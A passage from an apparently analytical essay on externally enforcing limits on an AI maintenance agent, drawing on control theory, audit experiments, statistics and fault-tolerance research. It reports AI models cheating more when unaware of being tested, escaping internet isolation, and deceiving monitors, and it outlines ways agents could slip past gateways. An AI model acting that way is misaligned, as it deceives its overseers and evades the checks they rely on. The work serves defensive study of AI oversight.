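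Checking takes time as well. If the gateway takes half a second to check each command, a job with 300 commands takes two and a half minutes longer, and approval by a person would take far longer. More elaborate policies are harder to evaluate quickly. An exact worst-case calculation like the one in the file-transfer example has to consider every combination of facts, which means 64 combinations for six facts and more than a trillion for 40. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a faster approximation that never understates the risk but may overstate it, so it may block some safe actions.

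The bound also has to be precise enough for a machine to apply. An engineer who tells the agent "never change production machines" can leave the agent to work out whether this covers a database server that staging and production share. An engineer who programs the gateway has to decide this in advance, along with whether restarting a machine counts as changing it. Some bounds, such as "do nothing the customer would object to", can't be expressed as a list of addresses. The company could have another language model judge such cases, but it would be relying on a component that nobody can analyze completely, which is what Anderson's size requirement was meant to prevent.

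### What the cyber agencies recommend

In May 2026, six government cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on AI agents. Much of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) applies the reference monitor without using the name. The agencies recommend that a central decision point verify an agent's identity and permissions for each request. They warn against checking permissions only at startup, because an attacker could exploit an approval that is no longer valid. Checking each request corresponds to Anderson's requirement that the check always run.

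Several other recommendations aim to prevent tampering. Organizations should set constraints that agents cannot override, stop agents from changing their own privileges, and deny them write access to logs. If an agent asks to delete a log, the request should wait for a person's approval. The designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and the agencies explicitly say not to delegate this decision to the agent.

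The agencies also warn that agents may misrepresent their actions, and they don't want organizations to rely on an agent's report alone. They recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs, and alerts when an agent's stated intentions differ from its behavior.

They say less about keeping the enforcer simple. An appendix advises organizations to use only components they fully understand, but the main text recommends layers of safeguards that include machine-learning filters and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. These layers may catch breaches that a simple rule would miss, but they are much harder to verify than a list of addresses. A claim that they are perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense would therefore not be credible.

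One of the agencies' examples shows why permissions have to be narrow as well as strictly enforced. An organization gives an agent broad access to company devices so that it can install updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and a gateway that enforced those permissions perfectly would still have let it delete the logs.

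The agencies accept that these measures will make agents less efficient. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to prioritize containment and reversibility over efficiency. They also treat enforcement as a supplement to a well-behaved agent, not a substitute for one. In a follow-up that July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for strong model alignment and safety testing alongside controls that keep agents within their authorized functions. For the maintenance agent, alignment and testing would lower *b*, and the controls would lower *m*.

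## What an enforcer needs besides integrity

The company's gateway would fail if it relied on the agent's own labels to tell production machines from staging ones, even if nobody could bribe, alter or bypass it and it applied its rule to every command. Those properties are therefore not enough for external enforcement, contrary to premise 5.

If the agent labels every machine at the start of each job, the gateway stops the 50 slips in which the labels are right but the agent pastes in the wrong address. The gateway follows its rule correctly when it lets through the other 150 forbidden changes, because the agent has labeled those production machines "staging".

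An enforcer can also have false information that the executor had no part in, so it would not be enough for a defender of premise 5 to reply that the labels are a form of influence and that integrity rules out any influence by the executor. Suppose the company's staff keep a list of production machines. The agent cannot edit the list, but it omits one machine in ten. If it also omits one in ten of the machines that the agent wrongly tries to change, the gateway stops 180 breaches and lets 20 through.

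The gateway's information must therefore be both accurate and independent of the agent, and that independence is easy to lose. If the agent routinely updates the inventory, the staff's list will soon contain the agent's own labels.

### Controllable and observable bounds

Supervisory control theory gives exact conditions for enforcing a bound from outside. Engineers developed it in the 1980s for systems such as factories and communication networks, where separate events follow one another at unpredictable times. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) examines which behaviors a supervisor can impose on such a system when it can block some events, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown.

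Let *L* be the set of all histories, or sequences of events, that the system can produce, and let *K* be the histories that stay within the bound. If a history is in *K*, all its earlier stages must be too. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), call *K* controllable if

*K*Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*,

where Σ<sub>u</sub> is the set of events that the supervisor cannot block. In words, take any history within the bound and add an unblockable event that could happen next. The longer history must still be within the bound. If the supervisor receives every event, it can allow everything in *K* and nothing else if and only if *K* is controllable.

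*On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) covers supervisors that miss some events. For these supervisors, *K* must also be observable. This means that if two histories in *K* look the same to the supervisor and the same event could follow either, that event must keep both within the bound or take both outside it. Otherwise the supervisor would have to allow the event after one history and block it after the other, without being able to tell them apart.

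A model of a single machine with three states illustrates both conditions. The machine starts in staging, and staff may promote it, meaning put it into service as a production machine. The bound is that the machine must never reach the state "breach".

| State | A change leads to | A promotion leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Staging | Production |
| Production | Breach | – |

*K* therefore contains every history with any number of changes and then at most one promotion, with nothing after it. Staff decide on promotions, so the gateway cannot block them. If the gateway can block changes and receives notice of each promotion, *K* is controllable and observable. The gateway allows changes until the promotion and blocks them afterwards.

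Suppose the agent has installed a script that updates the machine every night without going through the gateway. The gateway can no longer block a change. The history "promotion" is within the bound, but "promotion, change" is outside it, so *K* is no longer controllable. The gateway could keep the machine within the bound only by blocking the promotion. If the company gave it that power, no machine with such a script could go into service.

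Suppose instead that the gateway can block every change but staff update its inventory only on Mondays. On Thursday, a machine they promoted on Tuesday has the same entry as one still in staging. The gateway should block changes to the promoted machine and allow changes to the staging machine, but it can't tell them apart, so *K* is not observable. Even a gateway with perfect integrity must either let some breaches through or block all changes, including those to staging machines. Zhao's auditor faced the same problem after the fact, when two different histories left the same log.

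An enforcer that lacks information often has to block more than necessary. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two vehicles share a one-way track with four sections and must never be in the same section. Lights and detectors stand at only some of the junctions. The supervisor they compute holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section, even though the other three sections are empty by then.

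Sometimes there is no single best compromise. Suppose the gateway can lock the page on which staff promote machines, but receives no notice when they use it. It can lock the page and allow changes, or open the page and block changes. Either policy respects the bound, but each forbids something the other allows, and opening the page while allowing changes would permit a breach. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) identifies a stricter condition that avoids this difficulty. Combining any two sets of histories that meet this condition gives another set that meets it, so there is always a largest one.

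Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves a similar result for monitors of AI agents. A monitor can always give the correct verdict if and only if histories that look the same to it call for the same verdict. This condition can fail for ordinary reasons. If the monitor receives the word "approved" without a job number, approval for one job looks like approval for another. If approvals expire after six events and a filter removes routine events before they reach the monitor, an expired approval may look recent. Ferrando also points out that a model's claim that an action was approved is not evidence that it was.

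### Rules that a halting monitor cannot enforce

A monitor that observes every step of a program and can halt it at any moment still cannot enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies such monitors, including firewalls and reference monitors, which halt a program when it is about to break a rule. Because they can base their decisions only on the run so far, they can enforce at most *safety properties*. These are rules that forbid some bad event. Any violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

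"Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor needs only two states, one before the program has read a file and one after, and it halts any program that tries to send a message in the second state. In practice, somebody also has to find every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some may be deeply buried.

The rule that a seller must serve every customer who has paid is not a safety property. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but if the seller does nothing, the monitor has no step to block. The maintenance agent's company would have the same problem with a rule that the agent must restart every machine it takes offline. As long as a machine is offline, the agent may still restart it, so the record never proves a violation, and halting the agent would only prevent it from restarting the machine.

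A deadline turns this into a safety property, because after, say, ten minutes the record proves a violation. But the gateway still cannot enforce it by halting the agent because, as Schneider observes about a similar rule, a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time. In supervisory control, a clock tick is an event that the supervisor cannot block.

Rules about information flow are even harder to enforce, because no single run shows whether the program broke them. Suppose an agent proposes a meeting at three o'clock if a confidential salary is above a certain figure and at four o'clock if it is below. An email proposing three o'clock looks harmless, and it leaks information only because the agent would have proposed four if the salary had been lower. A monitor can prevent this leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as no emails after reading the salary file, but that would also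 block emails that reveal nothing.

Monitors that can insert actions can enforce some rules that halting monitors cannot. For example, the gateway might restart an offline machine itself. But it would have to start the right services in the right order, and it could get this wrong just as the agent could. With robots, even halting takes skill. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, notes that stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The survey also notes that the same command can have different consequences in different situations, so an enforcer needs information about the robot's state as well as its commands.

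### Enforcers that make mistakes

The argument against self-certification concerns the executor's competence as well as honesty, but premise 5 covers only the enforcer's integrity, even though enforcers make mistakes too. The remote assistant for a Waymo car in Austin was outside the car and had no apparent reason to mislead it, but still gave it the wrong answer about a school bus.

An even simpler mistake is failing to set up the boundary at all. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* reports that in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the models had internet access because of a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator. One security executive told Axios that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment holding, the environment becomes the vulnerability.

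As before, *m* is the share of attempted breaches that the enforcer misses, so an absent enforcer has an *m* of 1. Suppose the company spreads its 10,000 jobs evenly over 50 gateways, and each gateway faces four attempted breaches. If 49 of them miss one attempt in 100, they let through about two breaches in total. If an engineer forgot to connect the fiftieth, it lets through all four, and its log shows no blocked commands, as it would if the agent had attempted no breaches.

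Even an existing boundary may fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

Ferrando sets out four conditions that together guarantee a gate will prevent every breach. Every action must pass through the gate before it takes effect. The gate must reject every forbidden action. An action must not go ahead if the gate rejects it or fails to answer. The gate must decide on actions one at a time, with an up-to-date record of what has already happened.

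The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the rule is that at most one database server may be offline at a time, and two agents ask to take down different servers at the same moment. If the gateway checks both requests before carrying out either, it finds no server offline and approves both. The condition about failing to answer is often unpopular because a crashed gateway then stops all maintenance. If operators let commands through during a crash, maintenance can continue, but compliance with the rule is no longer guaranteed.

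Human enforcers need adequate working conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. An engineer who has to approve 300 commands an hour has 12 seconds for each. Even if she is incorruptible, she may approve a change to a production machine because she doesn't have time to look up the machine.

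### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

An enforcer's integrity can depend on who hires and pays them. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and send their results to the state regulator, which can fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

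*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that covered 473 plants. To check the audits, engineering colleges repeated some of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

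Some of these auditors probably lacked information as well as integrity. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements for the lower amount, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that they often did not.

For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. The colleges rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

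Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. We can also roughly estimate from the published figures how reliable a report of compliance was, if we assume that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that really exceeded the limit | 44% | 39% |
| Share of those that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
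| Chance of a violation given a clean reading | 34% | 8% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the difference came from the terms of their work rather than from better selection of auditors.

Better information made the regulator more effective only where it was prepared to act. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a later account by the research center behind the work, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants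 far above the limits, so plants slightly above them had less reason to change.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution rose sharply when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Gujarat nevertheless extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015, according to J-PAL, using software that assigns auditors at random so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose.

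### Who checks the enforcer

In the experiment, the auditors checked the plants and the colleges checked the auditors, but nobody checked the colleges. If every enforcer needs its own enforcer, the chain never ends, and external enforcement only moves the problem of trust to another party.

The chain can end because an enforcer can be much simpler than the system it controls. In another of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms, so there are 25 combinations of positions. The supervisor opens and closes doors so that the two never meet and can always return to their starting rooms. It needs only two states, so an engineer can check it completely in a few minutes. Other engineers can repeat the check, so nobody has to trust the first one.

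More complicated bounds can often be split up. For a small factory with three machines, Ramadge and Wonham first computed a single supervisor with 96 states and 302 transitions, which was too large to print in their article. Four much simpler supervisors running side by side, each enforcing one rule, have exactly the same effect. An engineer can check each one separately, as long as someone also checks that together they don't bring the factory to a standstill.

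People and organizations cannot be inspected this way, so their motives matter more. In Gujarat, the colleges were certified to audit a different class of plants, so the plants in the experiment could never become their clients. The colleges therefore did not share the auditors' reason to please the plants. To get a false reading past both, a plant would have had to win over an auditor it had not chosen and a college whose visit it could not predict.

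Each further check can also cover less of the work. An auditor who falsifies 15 readings, each with a 20% chance of being rechecked, has a 0.8<sup>15</sup>, or about 3.5%, chance of escaping every recheck. The colleges could therefore catch persistent cheats while repeating only a fifth of the work.

Another way to check an enforcer is to give it a case with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The maintenance company could set up a dummy production machine and send it a forbidden command every day. If the command gets through, the gateway is faulty or, like the fiftieth gateway above, was never connected. The test doesn't need another enforcer, because the company already knows the command should be blocked.

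An engineer who inspects the gateway can verify that it blocks every machine on its list, but not that the list includes every production machine. Checking that requires looking at the machines themselves, for instance by recording which ones receive customer traffic. Gujarat has since also moved toward direct measurement, with sensors that send the regulator live readings of particulate emissions. These readings don't come from an auditor with a client to please, but someone still has to calibrate the sensors and keep the plant from tampering with them.

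The chain is much harder to end when the enforcer is itself a large AI model. Nobody can inspect such a model completely, and it may share the executor's errors or, like Anthropic's monitor, accept the executor's reasoning. Testing it on known cases still helps, but a good score does not guarantee the right verdict on a case unlike them.

### Premise 5 restated

Premise 5 is false as it stands, since an enforcer with perfect integrity can still let breaches through. The strongest version that survives is longer:

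> 5*. An external enforcer can hold an executor to a bound without relying on the executor's competence or honesty if blocking can enforce the bound and the enforcer has integrity, applies the bound competently, gets enough information from independent sources to tell permitted steps from forbidden ones, and can block every forbidden step before it takes effect.

The contrast with self-certification still holds, because none of these conditions requires the executor to notice or admit anything. The company can also check most of them before the agent starts its first job, by testing the gateway, comparing the inventory with customer traffic and looking for routes that bypass the gateway. It could not establish *c* and *h* this way, because they depend on what the agent will notice and report in situations that have not yet arisen.

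The executor's abilities still affect how hard the conditions are to meet. A gateway may cover every route an honest but careless agent would take and still leave open one that a more capable agent finds by searching. The "every" in 5* is then much harder to satisfy, even though the rule and the gateway are the same.

Some bounds will never meet the conditions. For example, the company may not want the agent to use what it learned from one customer's files when it works for another, but no one could reliably tell from a record of its commands whether it did. The company can replace this bound with a stricter one that a gateway can enforce, such as requiring a separate agent with no shared memory for each customer. If that costs too much, the company has to rely at least partly on the agent.

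## Why error and intent call for different evidence

An agent that wants to change production machines can look for the kind of command that the gateway misses and then send only that kind, whereas an honest agent that changes them by mistake does not choose its commands to get past the gateway.

Say the gateway catches every forbidden command that the agent sends directly but none that it packs into a compressed script, and 1% of the agent's mistaken commands happen to be in such scripts. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of mistaken commands that are of kind *x*, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the gateway misses a command of that kind. The share of mistakes that get through is the average

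Σ *p*(*x*) *m*(*x*) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 1%.

For a deliberate agent, the figure that matters is the largest *m*(*x*) among the kinds of command it can find, which here is 100%.

The company can estimate the average from a log of past mistakes if future mistakes resemble them. The log can't establish the maximum, because it may not contain the worst kind of command. To establish the maximum, engineers have to show that no kind of command gets through, or search for gaps at least as well as the agent could.

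A bank fraud from the 1990s shows how far apart the two figures can be. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes how one of Britain's largest banks stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's mainframes were busy. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew the victim's money with his own PIN. A card hardly ever acquires another customer's number by accident, so years of ordinary withdrawals would not have revealed the flaw to the bank.

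Anderson and Needham call a network under an adversary's control "Satan's computer", because it may give wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast it with Murphy's computer, which fails by chance.

### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose the company tests its agent on 3,000 jobs and finds no breach in its own logs. If the breach rate is *b* and the jobs are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *b*)<sup>3000</sup>. At a breach rate of 0.1%, this chance is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller still. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on *b*. For *n* clean trials the bound is

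1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who report no complications. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

To apply the bound on the breach rate to real jobs, the company must also assume that the tests are representative. This assumption fails if the agent can tell a test from real use, as Volkswagen's cars could. An agent that breaches its limit in 5% of real jobs, but never in a job it recognizes as a test, will pass 3,000 tests, or three million, if it recognizes them all. The trials may still be independent, and the bound is still correct for the breach rate in tests, but it doesn't apply to the rate in real use.

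Partial recognition also weakens the bound. If the agent recognizes a share *d* of the tests and treats the rest like real jobs, its breach rate in tests is (1 − *d*)*b*, and the upper bound on *b* becomes

3 / (*n*(1 − *d*)).

With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1% if the agent recognizes 90% of tests. If it recognizes 99.9%, the bound is 100%, so the trials rule out nothing. The company doesn't know what share of tests the agent recognizes, and asking the agent would only produce another self-report.

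Even an executor that doesn't recognize tests can invalidate the bound by misbehaving only when it meets some trigger. Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk in real use if the trigger is expected to appear only a few times across all the tests. For example, if each test has a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing the trigger, there is a 37% chance that none of the company's 3,000 tests contains it.

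Honest errors have triggers too, such as an unusual way of naming machines. But if the company draws its tests at random from real jobs, these triggers appear as often in the tests as in use, and the bound holds. An agent that misbehaves deliberately could choose a trigger that no such sample would contain, such as any date after the tests end.

Recent models often recognize tests, though the effect on their behavior varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. A tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the model's cheating by a factor of about five.

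Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change the results, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed them a lot, and a false purpose moved them in the opposite direction from the true one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

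A company could correct for this if it knew the size and direction of the effect, but developers don't always publish them. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior.

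Making tests more realistic is another remedy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic, while the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. This is encouraging, but a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of six models could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance in every model.

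### Two checks that each miss one breach in twenty

A company that doubts its gateway might add a second check, such as a program that reviews each command separately. If each check misses 5% of forbidden changes and they fail independently, both miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

If the two checks each miss 5% of the agent's 200 attempted breaches per 10,000 jobs, and their misses are independent, the company should expect an average of one breach to get through in every two batches of 10,000 jobs. The 5% figures alone don't establish that independence. The share of attempts that gets through could be anywhere from zero, if the checks never miss the same command, to 5%, if they always miss the same ones.

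Even for honest mistakes, independence is only an assumption, as it was for the two reactor protection systems. Suppose that each check misses 1% of the easy breaches, which make up 90% of the total, and 41% of the hard ones. Each still misses 5% overall. If the checks fail independently within each group, both miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%,

nearly seven times the original estimate. An agent that chooses its breaches can do much better than that.

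| Source of the 200 attempts | Share that both checks miss | Breaches that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, with independent checks | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| Mistakes, some of them hard for both checks | 1.7% | 3.4 |
| An agent that attempts only hard breaches | 16.8% | 34 |
| An agent that has found a change both checks always miss | 100% | 200 |

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of the independence assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Six programs never failed in a million random tests, and all but four of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed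 together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the number expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently.

Some of the students had made the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot the 180.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. The attempts used 23 models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs shared one error. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they computed the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger.

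Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model had written all five.

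An average of 131 failures per million would offer little reassurance if an opponent could choose the inputs. The worst groups of three programs failed on 419 of the million random tests. If the programs always give the same answer to the same input, the opponent needs to find only one of those 419 inputs and can then repeat it indefinitely.

### Crashed machines and lying machines

The difference between error and intent also affects how many computers a company needs. Suppose it keeps its inventory on several machines that must agree on each entry, even if up to *f* fail. A machine that crashes stops sending messages, while one with an arbitrary fault may do anything, including reporting to one machine that a server is in staging and to another that it is in production.

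If messages can be delayed for an unknown time, a crashed machine looks the same as a slow one. With *n* machines, the group therefore can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies before it decides. Any two sets of *n* − *f* machines have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. To prevent contradictory decisions, they need at least one common member, which can pass on what the first set decided. This requires

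*n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

If *f* machines may lie, one common member isn't enough, because it may be a liar. The sets need at least *f* + 1 members in common, so that at least one is truthful. Then *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

To survive one failure, the company needs three machines if they only crash, but four if they may lie.

The 3*f* + 1 bound first appeared in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), for a different model in which messages arrive within a known time and receivers know who sent them, but the messages are unsigned. The same three computer scientists made the problem famous in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which loyal generals have to agree on a plan although some of their colleagues are traitors.

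Three machines are too few to agree reliably when one may be faulty, even if messages arrive on time. Suppose B tells machine A that a server is in production, but C reports that B sent "staging". A can't tell whether B sent conflicting messages or C relayed B's message incorrectly. With a fourth machine, A can compare three reports of what B sent and take the majority.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, compare the bounds across models.

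| Timing of messages | Crashes | Arbitrary faults, unsigned messages | Arbitrary faults, signed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known time limit always holds | Any number | 3*f* + 1 machines | Any number |
| The limit is unknown, or holds only eventually | 2*f* + 1 machines | 3*f* + 1 machines | 3*f* + 1 machines |

So the familiar contrast between 2*f* + 1 and 3*f* + 1 applies to the second row. Bracha and Toueg proved the same bounds for systems with no time limit, using protocols that reach agreement with probability 1. In the first row, the gap is wider without signatures. It disappears with them because a lying machine can no longer misquote another without being detected.

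Whether a signature is good enough depends on the type of fault. Lamport and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which each message is a number *M*, and its signature is the remainder when *M* × *K* is divided by *P*, where *K* is a secret odd number and *P* is a power of two. If *P* is 2<sup>32</sup>, a random malfunction has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of producing the right signature for a given message. But an opponent who sees one signed message with an odd *M* can work out *K* with simple arithmetic and then sign anything. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend the scheme only against random malfunction, and treat protection against malicious intelligence as a problem for cryptographers.

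### Errors that act like opponents, and clumsy opponents

Errors can be as hard to catch as deliberate breaches. In the experiments above, random tests rarely exposed the shared mistakes, and adding more programs did not reliably remove them. Lamport and colleagues describe how a faulty hardware component may send a signal halfway between 0 and 1. Some machines read it as 0 and others as 1, so the component has the same effect as a traitor without any intent.

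Errors may also cluster in a few situations, which weakens the zero-failure bound. If the company's 3,000 test jobs come from 30 customers, and the agent's mistakes depend entirely on how a customer names its machines, the company has effectively run 30 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 10% of customers, not 0.1% of jobs.

The company's repairs can make the remaining errors look strategic. Each time the gateway blocks a mistaken command, engineers may find the cause and fix it. They don't learn of the mistakes the gateway misses, so a growing share of the agent's mistakes will be ones that get through. Knight and Leveson suggest a similar effect in their programs, where testing may remove the mistakes unique to one programmer and leave the ones that many people make.

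A misaligned system may be bad at hiding its misbehavior. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line about the benchmark and in 53% with it. Ordinary tests can catch a system that misbehaves this openly, and the rate they find may be a fair estimate of how often it misbehaves in real use. A system may also pursue a forbidden aim in some runs and abandon it in others, so running the same prompt again could expose it.

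A breach in a test shows that something is wrong, whether the agent made a mistake or misbehaved clumsily. A clean record rules out frequent mistakes and clumsy misconduct, but not an agent that waits to misbehave until it is less likely to be caught. An agent that misbehaves clumsily in one release may also be less clumsy in the next, as the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests.

### Designing for the worst case

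If no command the agent can send will change a production machine, no mistaken command will either. In the earlier formula, the average of *m*(*x*) can't exceed its maximum. Protocols that tolerate arbitrary faults also tolerate crashes for the same reason, as Dwork and colleagues point out. A company that can prove that the worst case is acceptable therefore doesn't need to know whether its agent is careless or hostile.

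Such proofs are hard to get, even for very small systems. The security protocols that Anderson and Needham discuss typically consist of two to five messages, yet one flaw went unnoticed for 12 years. Another, in a protocol that Needham had helped design, went unnoticed for 17.

Protection against the worst case also adds more overhead. With the fewest machines possible, the unsigned method of Lamport and colleagues may need 6 messages to agree on one value despite one traitor, 120 despite two and 3,024 despite three, unless the machines combine some of them. They argue that the only way to reduce this overhead is to make assumptions about which failures can occur. For a job where a breach would do little damage, it may be sensible to assume honest error and accept the risk of being wrong.

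Some defenses against a dishonest agent make honest mistakes more likely. If the company hides its list of production machines so that the agent can't look for machines missing from it, an honest agent can't use the list to check its own work.

Designing for the worst case doesn't help if the designers protect the wrong thing. Anderson and Needham describe prepaid electricity meters that took tokens bought in a shop. One system prevented customers from tampering with the amount of credit on a token but not with the tariff, so a token altered to charge a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour could keep a meter running almost forever.

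Agreement between machines has the same limitation. The methods of Lamport and colleagues ensure that all working machines use the same input, but not that the input is correct. If an employee records a production server as a staging server, four working inventory machines will agree on the wrong entry, and a gateway that no agent can defeat will let the change through.

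## How safety cases and AI control treat mistakes and misalignment

A company's argument that its agent is safe enough has to cover both honest mistakes and deliberate breaches. Google DeepMind separates the two before choosing safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways AI could seriously harm humanity into misuse, structural risks, mistakes and misalignment. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

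In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without knowing it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might cause a blackout by overloading a line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might confidently give its overseers an answer that it knows is wrong but that survives their scrutiny.

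Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to the complexity of the real world. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, because there is no opponent. They leave mistakes outside the scope of their paper, apart from listing four mitigations: making the AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" to verify that an action is safe, and deploying it in stages.

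These mitigations would all help an honest maintenance agent, but a hostile one could undo or exploit most of them. A more capable agent mixes up fewer machines and is also better at finding gaps in the gateway. A hostile agent would send harmful commands that the gateway fails to block. Staged deployment exposes common mistakes early, but a hostile agent can behave well until the last stage. Keeping the agent away from the most valuable databases is the only mitigation that works about as well for a hostile agent as for an honest one, provided the agent really has no route to them.

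The paper proposes two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train a model that doesn't pursue misaligned goals. This requires good oversight of the model's answers, partly with help from other AI systems. The second is meant to prevent severe harm if that training fails. It treats the AI as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who may be working for someone else, and relies on measures such as monitoring and limits on access.

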